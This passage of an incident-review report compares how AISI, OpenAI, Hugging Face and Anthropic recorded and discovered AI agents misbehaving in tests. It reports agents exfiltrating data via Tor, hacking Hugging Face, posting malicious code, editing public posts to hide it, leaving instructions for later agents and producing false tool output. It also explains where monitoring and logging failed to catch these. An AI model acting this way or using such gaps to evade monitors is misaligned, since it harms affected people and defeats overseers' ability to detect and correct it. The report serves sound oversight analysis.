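The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Because the team had transcripts of the runs, it could then search all of them with software and have experts examine the results.

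AISI had good records from the start because the runs were tests that it meant to study. However, it had no live monitoring of the runs, and it found the problem through general security monitoring of its network. That monitoring might not have raised an alarm if the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection. AISI is now introducing live monitoring that can flag or block such actions.

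An investigator can't rely on any single record. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, which would have misled anyone who read only the public page afterwards. An agent also left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. A reviewer who reads each run separately could miss this connection, because the messages were written in one run and read in another.

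Even with full records, AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional. AISI's analysis so far has found some evidence that the agent knew the people were real and some that it thought the situation was fictional.

### Detail compared with review

The Hugging Face case appears twice here because OpenAI and Hugging Face recorded it from opposite ends.

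| Case | Detail of the records | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's records | Level 4 | Nine days after the break-in began | OpenAI, by tracing an alert and comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Times of individual actions, some activity, and a decision to stop the test earlier |
| Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face's records | Roughly Level 2 or 3 | About two days | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Which model and company were behind the agents |
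| Claude incidents | Level 4 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Live review, and a check of internet access |
| AISI test | Level 4, judging by its account of what the agent considered | Up to three days | AISI's security team, from network traffic | Live monitoring of the runs |

Of the organisations involved, Hugging Face had the least detail about the agents but discovered its problem fastest. This was partly because it was the victim, and an intrusion stands out more on a victim's servers than in a test where agents are supposed to hack things. Hugging Face also had a model checking its security signals continuously, whereas Anthropic's transcripts went unchecked until somebody searched them.

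Earlier review would have made the biggest difference in the Anthropic and AISI cases. In OpenAI's case, people had reviewed some of the evidence but lacked a rule about when to stop. A shop could fail the same way if a clerk noticed that the agent was issuing refunds through an unapproved route, reported it, and was told the refunds looked correct.

Better records would have solved other problems, mostly ones that arose after the incidents were discovered. With timestamps on every action, METR would not have had to reconstruct the timeline. Copying each record to another machine as soon as the agent acted would have protected the record from resets. An independent log of executed commands would have exposed false tool output. None of these measures requires recording more of the model's reasoning or context, which OpenAI already had plenty of.

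### Who supplied the evidence

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the organisations whose agents were responsible. OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, assembled the data and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment apart from computing credits, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. It also says that, while negotiating the text, it was aware that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate.

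OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search would tend to miss agents that read the message board but did not attack. After METR asked how the dataset had been built, OpenAI eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. METR substantially expanded and revised its findings as a result.

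Hugging Face's evidence is the most independent check on OpenAI's account, because the two companies investigated separately before they compared credentials. Anthropic's and AISI's accounts have less outside support so far. Both organisations said they were arranging reviews by METR. GitHub, where AISI's agents posted the malicious code, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

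According to The Decoder, METR had said before its investigation that a full inquiry should cover several questions, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. METR expected such an inquiry to take weeks or months. It spent six days at OpenAI and investigated neither question. The explanation that training rewarded the agents for cheating is therefore based on OpenAI's own reading of training records that METR did not examine.
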